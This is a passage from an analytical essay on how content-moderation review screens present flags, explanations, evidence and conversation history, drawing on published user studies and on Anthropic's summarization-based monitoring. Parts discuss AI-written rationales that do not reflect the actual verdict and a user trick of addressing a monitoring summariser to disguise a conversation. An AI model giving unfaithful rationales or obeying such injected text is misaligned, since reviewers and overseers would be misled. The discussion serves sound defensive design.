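The explanation often comes from a different system than the one that raised the flag. If the game company asked a language model to explain the classifier's 0.71, the model couldn't see how the classifier reached that score and would only give its own reading of message 24. A similar problem arises if a company flags messages with Nemotron's fast mode and explains the flags with the slower one, because the second run might reach a different verdict. In *RealGuard* (2026), a separate component writes the rationale for auditors. In one failure case, the system labelled a harmful response harmless, and the component wrote that the response contained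 no harmful content. An auditor might have mistaken this rationale for a second opinion.

A single model can have the same problem. OpenAI advises asking gpt-oss-safeguard to decide and then justify, and its sample output puts the verdict before the rationale. The model writes in order, so the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. The rationale may accurately summarise the model's earlier reasoning, but nothing guarantees this. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning itself can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

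*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by removing one step at a time. Removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models, including the gpt-oss family on which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step was useless, since the model may have reached the same answer another way. The figures also may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, because the main comparison used sentiment and maths questions and the model's extra training could have changed its behaviour. But models evidently differ a great deal, so a company should run this test on its own model before presenting the written reasoning as the cause of a flag.

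Written reasoning can also omit what mattered. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a source text they were supposed to follow faithfully. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. An operator reading such a trace would have no way to notice the omission, though this wasn't a moderation task either.

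Other faults are easier to spot because the reasoning contradicts the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then label the item safe, or argue that an item is harmless and then label it unsafe. The researchers reduced both faults by training on rationales that apply the policy correctly and support the verdict. But a second model wrote those rationales after being given the right answer. This training could teach a model only to write reasons that match its verdicts, which would make the remaining errors harder to see. The researchers recognise this risk and added a training step to tie the reasoning to the decision inside the model.

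A verdict can also be correct while the reason given for it contains false claims. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested models that judge whether memes are harmful. They split each rationale into single claims about the image and checked each one against it. With the simplest method, the image supported between 69% and 81% of the claims, depending on the model and the set of memes. On one set, a more elaborate method raised accuracy from 66.4% to 78.9%, but the share of supported claims fell from 73.3% to 71.4%. Some rationales correctly called a meme harmful but named the wrong target. The researchers then trained a model to make supported claims, which raised the share above 94% on all four sets, though the training rewarded the same measure they used in the test.

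The screen should keep the recorded trigger separate from anything a language model has written. The heading "Why this was flagged" should cover only facts the system logged, such as the classifier, score and threshold. The model's text could go under "AI-written comment, may not be why this was flagged". Before showing the comment, software can check that the clause it cites exists and that any words it quotes appear in the conversation. These checks catch some fabrications, but a comment can pass both and still have had nothing to do with the verdict.

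A button that prompts the model for more reasons would be risky, because an operator could mistake the new reasons for further evidence. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), a model's output indicated that no further reasons were needed to call a post toxic. When prompted differently, the model gave new ones, including victim blaming, which its original justification hadn't mentioned.

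### Message 24, badly and well

Here is the original reason code next to a better one.

| Field | Badly | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Unsafe content | Threats 3.2: implied threat of physical harm |
| Trigger | (none) | Threat classifier, which read message 24 only |
| Score | 0.71 | 0.71 (flags above 0.60); about 1 in 20 flags in this range were real threats |
| Severity | (none) | High if real; the message mentions "tomorrow" |
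| Suggested action | (none) | Read messages 9 to 24 and decide tonight |
| Versions | (none) | Classifier 5.2; policy of 1 September 2026 |

An operator can't absorb all of this in a few seconds, so the screen might open with one line, "Possible implied threat, mentions tomorrow: read from message 9", and show the rest after a click. The operator can also see from the trigger line that the score does not reflect the earlier messages.

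A language model might instead have produced "The sender is stalking the recipient and plans to attack them at the bus stop tomorrow." This is more specific than "Unsafe content (0.71)", and an operator could act on it immediately, but it presents a guess about the sender's intentions as fact.

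## Choosing and displaying the evidence

Message 24 has a reason code for a suspected implied threat. To check this, the operator has to look at some of the content, and the company has to decide which part to show and how to mark it. A display that works for a slur doesn't work for a veiled threat or a video.

| Form of evidence | Shows well | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, each tagged with its role | Slurs, open threats, insults aimed at a group | Anything the words only imply |
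| Exact quotation | Blackmail demands, drug sales, a stated plan to self-harm | A pattern spread over many messages |
| Statement of what the text implies | Stereotypes, coded language, veiled threats | Whether the author meant it |
| Marked image region or audio timestamp | A weapon, a hate symbol, a spoken slur | Harm that arises only from picture and caption together |
| Match with known material | Copies of illegal images or terrorist videos | Anything new |

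The tags make a highlight more useful than colour alone. In Calabrese and colleagues' example, "immigrants are parasites", the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic (a trait, such as religion or ethnicity, that the hate speech rule covers), and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The operator can see at once that the post has both parts the rule requires. If the target were a football team, the operator could see just as easily that the protected characteristic tag was missing.

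When an item matches known material, the operator needs different details: which list it matched, how it is classified there and how close the match is. For child abuse images, that may be nearly all the operator needs, since no caption would make the image acceptable. A terrorist video is harder to judge, because a journalist may have posted it to report on it. An audio timestamp should start a few seconds before the suspect words, so that the operator hears the whole sentence and the tone. A transcript alone can contain a wrong word or fail to show that the speaker was joking.

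Most of the experiments have used text. One exception is *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), which tested AI models that point out faults in AI-made video adverts. This is quality control rather than moderation, but the reviewers had a similar job. They accepted 90% of the findings about garbled lettering and 61% of those about a product's shape, colour, logo or markings. Perhaps anyone can see that lettering is garbled, while judging a shape requires comparing it with the real product.

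The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products, but only 46% of the model's findings matched labels from people who hadn't seen them. Seeing the findings also led people to report more faults. On 60 of the adverts, reviewers without the findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, against 58% for the majority of reviewers who had them on screen. We can't tell from the study whether the findings revealed faults that people overlook or persuaded them of faults that weren't there.

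### Tagged words at Snapchat

Calabrese and colleagues asked their 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each, 800 with each of three displays. One display showed only the post, another added the text of the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and the third tagged the relevant words as in the example above. The researchers varied the order of the displays and rotated the three batches of posts among them, so an easy batch couldn't explain the result.

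The policy text had no detectable effect on speed (the estimate was 0.02 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32). The tags saved 1.34 of the 18.14 seconds per review, or 7.4%. In the looser queue described earlier, with 10,890 flags a day, the tags would save about four of the 54 hours of daily review.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With tags, nine moderators became clearly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. Those three all saw the tags in their first batch, when they were also getting used to unfamiliar posts. With the policy text, five became faster and seven slower. Experienced moderators already know the policy, so it isn't surprising that the text didn't help. Of the 25 moderators, 15 said they consistently used the tags and two said the same of the policy text. The tags were also the preferred display for 21 of them.

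Although decisions were faster, the researchers found no significant change in accuracy. They had deliberately included errors to keep the task realistic. In each batch, 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct tags, 10% were hateful but had wrong tags, and 10% broke no rule but had tags that made them look hateful. Accuracy didn't change significantly on either kind of error.

The harmless posts are the better test of whether wrong tags mislead moderators, because a moderator who trusted wrong tags on a hateful post would still have reached the right verdict. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts per display, for a total of 2,000 judgements, so a large drop in accuracy would probably have been visible. But nine in ten flags were correct in this experiment, while eleven in twelve would be false in the looser queue. Moderators might treat tags differently if they were usually wrong.

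People had made the original tags, and the researchers changed some of them to create the errors. They didn't use a model because the best published one scored only 53% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They also wrote that no available model could match the 80% accuracy they had simulated. That published model dates from 2022, so both remarks are a poor guide to what a company could build now. A company that wants to save the 1.34 seconds should measure how often its own tags are right.

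### Spelling out what a post implies

Tags can only mark words that appear in the post. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone telling a woman to let "one of the boys" carry something because it's too heavy for her, where no single word is offensive. The paper's system instead adds a short statement naming the targeted group, women, and the implication that women are physically weak. If a post sounds hostile but is harmless, the statement explains why it's harmless, for example that it swears without expressing prejudice.

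*BiasX* (2023) tested such statements on 454 crowdworkers, who each judged the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten sounded toxic but weren't. The workers chose among four options, from allowing a post to blocking it for everyone. Before taking part, they had four rounds of training and had to label two straightforward posts correctly, according to the study's preprint. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four displays.

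| Explanation shown | Correct on subtly toxic posts | Correct on harmless posts that sound toxic | Correct on all posts | Median time per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 61.8% | 10.6 s |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 61.7% | about 15 s |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 61.8% | about 15 s |
| Written by experts | 51.3% | 63.7% | 66.5% | about 15 s |

The expert explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 points. Explanations from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, raised accuracy on those posts by 2.4 points but lowered it on harmless posts by 2.1, leaving no gain overall. With about 113 workers per display and ten posts of each kind, differences of two points could easily be due to chance.

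GPT-3.5's explanations had a small effect on average but large effects on some individual posts. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites, which lowered the share of workers who judged the post correctly from 55.4% without an explanation to 39.8%. For a post mocking a transgender woman, GPT-3.5 correctly identified the implication, and its explanation raised accuracy from 39.7% to 60.2%, slightly more than the experts' explanation did.

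GPT-3.5 explained six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 explained eight correctly, so the 2.4 points probably understate what a newer model could do. The 7.2 points may be close to the upper limit, because the researchers wrote the expert explanations themselves and chose posts whose correct labels they agreed on. An explanation that names the implied insult nearly reveals the correct label. Even so, workers who saw one mislabeled nearly half of the subtly toxic posts.

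The workers couldn't tell how much the explanations were helping. About 77% of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations said they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those who saw the experts' explanations. A company that only asked its operators whether they found the explanations useful would have missed the difference in how much the two sets helped.

### Why tags saved time and explanations cost it

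The Snapchat moderators mostly saw open hatred and had to answer yes or no. A tag showed them where to look, and they could stop once they had found the target and the insult. The crowdworkers had to choose among four levels of severity, often for posts with no offensive words. An explanation gave them a new claim to check against the post.

Showing the name of the targeted group added about four seconds, too long to be explained by reading a word or two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to extra thinking. Workers also found this display harder, with 56% calling the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those given a full explanation. A worker who sees the word "women" beside a remark about carrying boxes still has to work out what is wrong with the remark.

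The participants also differed. The crowdworkers started at a median of 10.6 seconds a post, while the professionals averaged 18.14 seconds. The professionals probably had more time to save, although a median and an average aren't directly comparable. Neither study tested the other's display, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the people, the task or the posts.

A sensible policy would be to tag the words when they contain the violation and to state what the text implies only when they don't. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts. Software would then have to recognise which posts are difficult, which doesn't seem easy given the routing experiments described earlier.

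### Later experiments with highlights and findings

Neither study appears to have been repeated with professional moderators and current models, but researchers have since tested related displays on other people. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts they used, in both the question and their answer. Each of 63 students then checked ten answers to maths or reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Some students saw only highlighted answers and the others saw only plain ones.

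The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students recognised correct answers slightly more often (84% against 79%) but caught fewer wrong ones (55% against 72%). On these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. In a queue where eleven flags in twelve are false, the same effect would lower overall accuracy. Snapchat's moderators showed no such loss of accuracy on harmless posts, perhaps because of their experience, but a company shouldn't assume that its own operators will be as careful.

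Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, tested whether short written findings about conversations between people and chatbots help people judge the conversations' toxicity. Each of 232 participants, recruited online, judged 28 conversations, seven with each of four displays. Every display included the verdict of one demographic group of earlier annotators, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of all annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% with the findings.

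The content of the findings mattered more than their form. The helpful findings came from a language model trained to pick out only what the existing verdict didn't already convey. Findings from another method, which looks for anything that predicts toxicity, left accuracy at 48.0%. A predicted verdict without any findings didn't help either, at 48.2%. (A later section discusses showing evidence without a verdict.) If the same holds for message 24, showing the recipient's request to be left alone would add much more to the 0.71 than highlighting the words that produced it.

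### Checking quotations and highlights

When software checks that the words a language model quotes appear in the conversation, it should display them from the stored original, not from the model's output. An exact search will reject some quotations that the model did not invent, for instance where the sender wrote "k1ll" to get past a filter and the model corrected the spelling. The search can allow for such spelling changes as long as the screen shows what the sender wrote. The software should also confirm who wrote the words. If the recipient had written "see you at the bus stop tomorrow", the quotation would be accurate but the case against the sender would fail.

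An accurate quotation can also reverse a post's meaning. One post in the Snapchat experiment reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The writer is rejecting the insult, and the original explanation tagged "Shut up" as disagreement. To create an error, Calabrese and colleagues removed that tag and kept the ones on "Women" and "are scum". Searching the post for the highlighted words would not catch this error, because they all appear in it.

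The simplest protection is to show the whole message with the flagged part highlighted, rather than an excerpt. For a long post, the company can run its classifier on both the excerpt and the full text. If the excerpt scores much higher, it probably leaves out something that matters. This check fails when the classifier doesn't recognise disagreement, so the operator still needs a quick way to open the full text. The Snapchat moderators said they had to read whole posts for context even with good tags.

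The highlighted words may also have had no effect on the score. If the screen highlights "tomorrow" in message 24, the company can delete that word and run the classifier again. If the score falls from 0.71 to 0.30, the word mattered, but if it falls only to 0.69, something else produced the flag. Deleting a word can also change the score simply by leaving an odd sentence, so the company should try deleting other words for comparison. If a message contains two threats, deleting either one may barely change the score, so the company should also delete both together.

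A highlight that fails this test can still be good evidence. For example, people made the Snapchat tags without reference to any classifier, and the tags saved time. Passing the test also doesn't make a highlight helpful. According to *BiasX*, a 2020 paper by Carton, Mei and Resnick reported that explanations based on a classifier's input features didn't help people detect its mistakes about toxicity. The screen should therefore label the two kinds of highlight differently, perhaps as "words that raised the score" and "words relevant to the rule".

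### Making the evidence less distressing

Operators can suffer from looking at this material all day, so some tools soften what they see. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on images, in which blurring and greyscale led to more positive emotions without making moderators less accurate. Distress fell further when moderators could remove the blur as needed. Text is harder to soften because the harm lies in its meaning.

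HateBuffer covers the target of a hateful comment with a grey box and replaces offensive words with milder ones. In one comment, a country's "downfall" becomes its "embarrassing moment". The operator can click to see the original. Park and colleagues tested it on 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated before. They used 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the original comments with the target and offensive words marked. The other groups saw the target hidden, the language softened, or both with the option to reveal the original.

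All three altered displays made the hateful comments seem milder, lowering the average severity rating from 3.94 to between 3.56 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. But participants' mood worsened and their fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups. Even so, 75% of those who saw only softened language said it had helped their well-being. In interviews, some participants said that clicking to reveal the original gave them time to prepare. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so it can't show whether these reported benefits would matter over months of this work.

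Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. Recall was highest, at 71%, in the group that could reveal the originals, compared with 62% for unaltered comments, but this difference wasn't significant. The two groups that saw softened language took longer, at 25 to 26 minutes for the 100 comments, compared with 18 for the others.

The researchers chose comments that made sense without the news article and picked the best of several machine-written paraphrases by hand. Without that selection, a live system would sometimes soften a threat until it no longer looked like one. The lower severity ratings are also a concern if operators choose penalties by how bad a comment seems. Hiding the target removes part of the evidence, since hate speech rules depend on who the target is. Half of the group that saw only this feature disagreed that it helped them moderate. Given these results, softened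 text makes more sense as an option than as the default. The original should be one click away, and the operator should open it before imposing a serious penalty.

### The snippet for message 24

Message 24 is seven words long, so the operator should see all of it, with "bus stop" tagged as a place and "tomorrow" as a time. Below it, under a separate heading, the screen can show message 9, where the recipient mentions the bus, and message 17, where they ask to be left alone. These lines would take less than ten seconds to read.

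An AI-written statement of what message 24 implies would be risky. A model that had read only that message might call it a plan to meet a friend, which could mislead the operator, just as the explanation of the Alabama joke misled the crowdworkers. A model that had read the whole chat might repeat the unsupported claim about a planned attack. The operator can use the quotations from messages 9 and 17 to make the connection without relying on either guess.

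The snippet leaves out the other 27 messages, including the six that follow the flagged one, so an operator can't tell from it whether the players know each other outside the game or were joking a minute earlier. It is also one-sided, because the software looked for messages that support the flag. Two doctors whom Guo and colleagues interviewed thought that automated findings could help with the lists of supporting and contradicting evidence that clinicians already make. Operators also need both kinds of evidence. If the recipient replied "ok, bring my charger" in message 25, that reply belongs in the snippet as much as message 17.

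## Showing what was said before and after

Software selected the three messages in the snippet for message 24. To check whether the selection is fair, an operator has to open the conversation, and their conclusion can depend on how much of the conversation the screen shows.

Suppose the recipient mentions their bus in message 9 of the chat, and in message 11 the sender asks whether they catch it every morning. The two lose a match, the sender blames the recipient, and in message 17 the recipient writes "leave me alone". In messages 19 to 23 they talk more calmly about the game's next update. The sender then writes "see you at the bus stop tomorrow".

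| Turns on the screen | Reading time | What an operator would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 24 only | 2 seconds | Two friends are arranging to meet |
| 19 to 24 | 15 seconds | The same, with more confidence, because they seem to be getting on |
| 9 to 24 | 40 seconds | Possibly a threat: the sender asked about the recipient's routine, and the recipient wanted no contact |

(The times assume ten words a message, except for message 24, and an ordinary reading speed.)

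Showing five earlier turns is worse than showing none here, because they make the sender look friendly and still leave out the reason to worry. The longest view also includes message 11, which the snippet left out. That message suggests that the sender didn't know the recipient's routine, so the two probably aren't friends who ride the same bus. This evidence isn't conclusive, and the turns after the flag could still change the interpretation.

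### Harms that no single message contains

Message 24 is suspicious once you know the background, but harassment may not contain a single suspicious sentence. For example, "Where are you?" is an ordinary question, but it is not ordinary to send it forty times in one evening after the recipient has stopped answering.

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The adult might ask about school, offer a gift in the game, ask whether the child's parents check their phone, and then suggest moving to another app. Each message on its own could come from a friendly teammate. The order of the messages matters, and so does the sender's age, which the text may never mention.

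A chatbot user's growing fixation on another person can be spread over weeks. On Monday the user asks how to get over a colleague, on Thursday how to find out where someone parks, and a week later what the sentence for stalking is. A reviewer who saw only the last question might take the user for a law student. The AI system's replies belong to the pattern too, since they may have discouraged the user or helped. (A later section covers the chatbot conversations that preceded a shooting in Canada.)

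### How often context changes a judgement

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these, such as sarcastic replies, were judged toxic only by the group that saw the context, and the other four only by the group that didn't.

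This result understates the importance of context because nearly all the comments were judged harmless with or without it. The group with context called 16 comments toxic, and the other group had missed nine of those. The group without context called 11 toxic, including four that the group with context judged harmless. The groups therefore disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them called toxic, so context mattered for a large share of the comments a moderator would care about. These numbers are tiny, however, and only three people in each group judged each comment, so some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement between raters.

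Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a much bigger effect, mostly in the other direction. Crowdworkers judged 8,018 tweets after seeing all the available earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. They called 18% of the tweets abusive alone and 10% in context. At least 46% of the tweets that looked abusive alone therefore stopped looking abusive in context. Many of these contained swearing between friends. In one exchange, a user announced a sweary phone call and another replied, in the same style, that they were hanging up.

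Tweets with more than five earlier tweets had the lowest share of abuse when read in context, at 6%, compared with 12% for tweets with just one. Only part of this difference can come from reading the longer history, because the tweets from long threads also had a lower share of abuse when read alone, at 14% compared with 20%.

The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect, perhaps because their comments came from different sites. Wikipedia editors are mostly polite, so an insult there may be worded as "Great argument!", while a lot of harmless talk on Twitter contains swear words. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, found something closer to the Twitter result in 10,000 posts from another comment collection. Seeing the previous post lowered the share of people who called a post toxic for 24.3% of posts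 and raised it for 9.6%. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. The labels without context came from an earlier project with different annotators, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the changes.

If a classifier reads one message at a time, the review queue fills with messages that look bad alone, like the sweary tweets, and showing operators the history will mostly help them clear innocent people. The sarcastic replies never reach the queue, so showing operators more context can't help with those. To catch them, the classifier itself would have to read the conversation.

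Context can also reveal which side a commenter is on. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) distinguishes hateful comments from "counter-hate", meaning replies that oppose hate. It reports that showing the comment being answered changed some labels from hate to counter-hate (8.4%) and others from counter-hate to hate (18.7%). An operator who can't see the earlier comment could punish someone who objected to an insult and take no action against someone who joined in.

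### Software that reads more than one turn

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving a classifier the previous comment and found no evidence that it helped. Xenos and colleagues offer an explanation. When they gave the previous post to Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, it made fewer errors on posts whose meaning depended on context, but those posts were too rare to noticeably change the average over the whole test set. A company that tests a context-aware classifier should therefore report the results on such posts separately.

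Newer work uses more of the conversation. *Context Matters* (2025) adds information about the person a reply is aimed at, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025) uses the structure of the discussion around a post. Both are about detecting abusive posts, which is easier than noticing that an adult's questions to a child have changed over a month. The 5% figure from Wikipedia is also a poor guide to grooming or fixation, where the evidence usually lies entirely in the pattern across turns.

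Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict which posts people would judge differently in context. Given one post that was sensitive to context and one that wasn't, the best version ranked the sensitive one higher about 80% of the time. Its only input was the post itself, which can be enough because some posts, such as the reply "NO!!", clearly depend on what came before. A review tool could use a similar model to open the history automatically only for flags where context is likely to change the judgment.

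### How the history view should work

The view should open at the flagged turn, with that turn marked, so the operator doesn't have to scroll through thirty messages to find it. The screen can show a fixed window around it, say ten turns before and five after, with a button to load more. Ten turns would include message 17 but not messages 9 and 11, so the messages from the snippet should appear as links that jump to their place in the chat.

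The Wikipedia study showed one earlier comment and the Twitter study showed all of them, so neither establishes how many a designer should show. A fixed number of turns is also an awkward unit, because ten turns may cover half a minute in a game and two weeks between former partners. Showing the last ten turns or the last hour, whichever is longer, would handle both cases a little better.

Showing moderators more of a conversation doesn't guarantee that they will read it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers then showed only one earlier comment and asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic compared with the comment being judged, which workers couldn't answer without reading it. For a suspected threat, the screen could include the question "Has the recipient asked the sender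 to stop?" The answer would also help a colleague who takes over the case.

The view should show who sent each message and when. Labels such as "sender" and "recipient" are easier to follow than invented usernames, but each person should keep the same label throughout, even when the "recipient" is writing. The time shows whether message 24 came a minute after "leave me alone" or the next evening. In a group chat, the view should also show which message each reply answers, because the line above may belong to a different exchange.

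Abusive messages tend to disappear more often than harmless ones. When Menini and colleagues tried to retrieve tweets that an earlier project had labelled, they recovered 55% of the harmless ones but only 38% of the abusive ones, probably because users had deleted them or Twitter had suspended the accounts. A review tool that loads the chat as it looks now may therefore omit the worst parts. It may also omit messages from the recipient, who might have been frightened into deleting "leave me alone". The tool should show deleted messages, marked as deleted, and both versions of an edited one, so that the operator knows if the sender changed message 24 to "see you online tomorrow" after the flag.

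For chatbot conversations, the operator needs to see the AI system's full replies. A user's message such as "Yes, that one" is unclear without the question it answers. If a user asks for a short story and the system proposes a stalker as the villain, the user's next message could look alarming on its own.

A user can also start a new session every night, so the flagged session contains only the latest step. The view should list related earlier sessions by date, with a line on why each is relevant, and open them only when the operator asks. If the chatbot keeps memories between sessions, the operator also needs to see them, because a reply may refer to something that isn't in the current conversation.

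### How much a user's report contains

When a user flags something, the service may have only what the user's device sends. The table draws on WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, the help pages of Messenger and PlayStation, Xbox's (2023) announcement of voice reporting, and PC Gamer's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"*, about the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive.

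| Report | What reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp chat | The last five messages the reported person or group sent to the user, with the sender's ID, the times and the message types |
| Encrypted Messenger chat | "Recent messages" from the conversation |
| Xbox voice chat, at its 2023 launch | A video of the last 60 seconds |
| PlayStation 5 voice chat | 40 seconds from the last five minutes |
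| Suspected cheating in Counter-Strike | Eight rounds of the match, or roughly ten minutes |

WhatsApp's five messages come from the person the user is reporting. If the game chat had taken place there, the report would include message 24 but not messages 9 and 17, since the recipient wrote both. The reviewer would see the sender's calm remarks about the update, followed by what looks like a friendly goodbye. A sender could also push message 24 out of the report by writing five harmless messages after it. This window works much better for spam, which usually looks like spam from the first line. (How a company can check that reported messages are genuine is a matter for the section on records.)

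On Xbox, players have to save the clip within a minute but can decide after the match whether to send it. PlayStation lets players choose 20 seconds from the last five minutes, then adds ten seconds on each side, which makes it slightly harder for them to cut out their own provocation. It also lets them choose "I'm Unsure" when they don't know who was speaking, which is better than making them guess.

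A minute of audio is enough for a reviewer to identify a slur, but not a campaign of harassment that lasted all evening. A service could link reports about the same two people so that the reviewer sees, for example, four short clips from four nights together.

### What Counter-Strike's conviction rates show

Overwatch, the review system in Counter-Strike, showed its reviewers far more than the other systems did. Valve, the game's developer, asked experienced players to watch replays of suspected cheaters. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, they could choose "Insufficient Evidence" or "Evident beyond a reasonable doubt" for each charge.

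PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reports conviction rates that Valve's John McDonald gave in a 2018 talk. Reviewers convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases submitted by players, and in 80% to 95% of those submitted by VACnet, Valve's cheat-detection model. In one game mode where Valve had quietly introduced VACnet, the conviction rate was 99% for a while.

These are the reviewers' verdicts, and Valve gave no independent check of who had cheated. VACnet learned from earlier Overwatch verdicts to estimate how likely a human reviewer was to convict on a given series of 140 shots. A high conviction rate therefore shows that it predicted reviewers well. If reviewers tended to mistake very good players for cheats, VACnet would learn to send reviewers more such players, and the conviction rate would stay high.

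The rates also don't include the cheats that VACnet failed to submit. Valve started with aimbots, programs that aim for the player, because they show up at the moment of a shot. McDonald said that subtle cheats remained difficult. Players report opponents for many reasons, including losing to them, and the rate for player-reported cases varied with school holidays and sales of the game.

The 70% to 85% of players' reports that didn't lead to a conviction weren't necessarily false, since the alternative to conviction was "Insufficient Evidence". Rock Paper Shotgun describes the eight rounds as a random part of the match. If so, the reviewer may have watched ten minutes that didn't include what the player reported, which is a good argument for opening a replay at the suspicious moment.

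Valve has since moved in that direction. Overwatch returned in Counter-Strike 2 in April 2024, still with sections of about ten minutes, according to GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?*. In August 2026 Valve began testing a version that picks out suspicious scenes and asks reviewers four questions about them, according to PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) explains that these verdicts train VACnet and don't directly affect the suspect. A short clip is easier to justify in this case, because a mistaken verdict only adds one bad training example.

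Blatant cheating then fell sharply, according to figures from the statistics site Leetify that Bauer cites in *Counter-Strike 2*. Leetify found an obvious cheater in 37.1% of top-rated matches before about 9 October 2026 and in 0.66% afterwards. Valve hasn't fully disclosed what it changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the clips.

### Summaries of long histories

A thirty-message game chat doesn't need a summary, but a chatbot user may have hundreds of long conversations, and a language model can help by summarizing them.

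*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic shows the context of requests to a feature that lets its AI model, Claude, operate a computer. A single request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Only the pattern over many requests distinguishes the two.

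The method has two stages. A model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of word fragments, into a summary of a few hundred, noting what the user wanted and whether anything happened in the real world. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, then fit into one prompt. From them, the model writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm, and cites representative interactions. Anthropic uses the level of harm to decide which reports a person should read. The model is also instructed to flag obvious harms that nobody listed in advance, and it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way.

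Anthropic's own staff compared a 2024 model's summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. With 96% accurate enough, a report built on 300 interactions would include about 12 summaries that weren't. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on overall patterns highly reliable, but they give no figure and say that quality is harder to measure at that level.

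The citations let an operator check the claims. An operator can't easily check the sentence "The user has become fixated on a colleague" because it doesn't cite any messages. "Asks where the colleague parks (3 May, turn 12)" can link to that turn in the history view, where the operator may find that the user was arranging a lift. The link should open the original message with a few turns before and after it.

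Links can't show what the summary left out, so Anthropic's reviewers read a random sample of the user's prompts as well as the cited ones. But they do this only if they agree that the summary points to a violation, so nobody reads the originals when a summary makes a dangerous user look harmless. A company can find such mistakes by regularly checking some of the histories whose summaries looked fine. It also has to expect users to write messages aimed at the summariser, such as telling it to describe the conversation as homework. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact prompt secret for this reason.

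### Privacy, reading time and a person's past

If operators read turns 9 to 24, or their equivalent, for each of the 10,890 daily flags in the looser queue, the reading alone would take about 121 hours, more than twice the 54 hours of review calculated earlier. Reading six turns per flag would take about 45 hours. The company can save most of this time by showing sixteen turns by default only for rules that depend on the longer context, such as those on implied threats, harassment and grooming. Operators rarely need sixteen turns to judge an open slur, though the previous turn may show that the writer was quoting someone.

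Showing more turns also exposes more private information. The recipient of message 24 may have talked about an illness in message 3, and the other people in a group chat have nothing to do with the case. A user who reports a chat has chosen to share part of it. On Xbox, only the player can start a recording, and the console erases the clip if the player doesn't send it. But when a classifier raises the flag, nobody in the conversation has agreed to share it. It seems reasonable to let operators see the fixed window freely, but to require a reason before they open earlier sessions and to record that they did. Summaries need the same protection, since "user is hiding a pregnancy from her family" is as private as the conversation it came from. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original text.

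The hardest decision is whether to show the sender's record. It's relevant evidence, because someone who has threatened people before is more likely to be doing so now. But an operator who has just read "two previous flags for threats" may read a threat into a harmless mention of a bus stop. In a queue where eleven flags in twelve are false, there is also about an 84% chance that both earlier flags were false, if the errors are independent. If the operator upholds the new flag because of them, the next operator will see a confirmed threat on the record as well.

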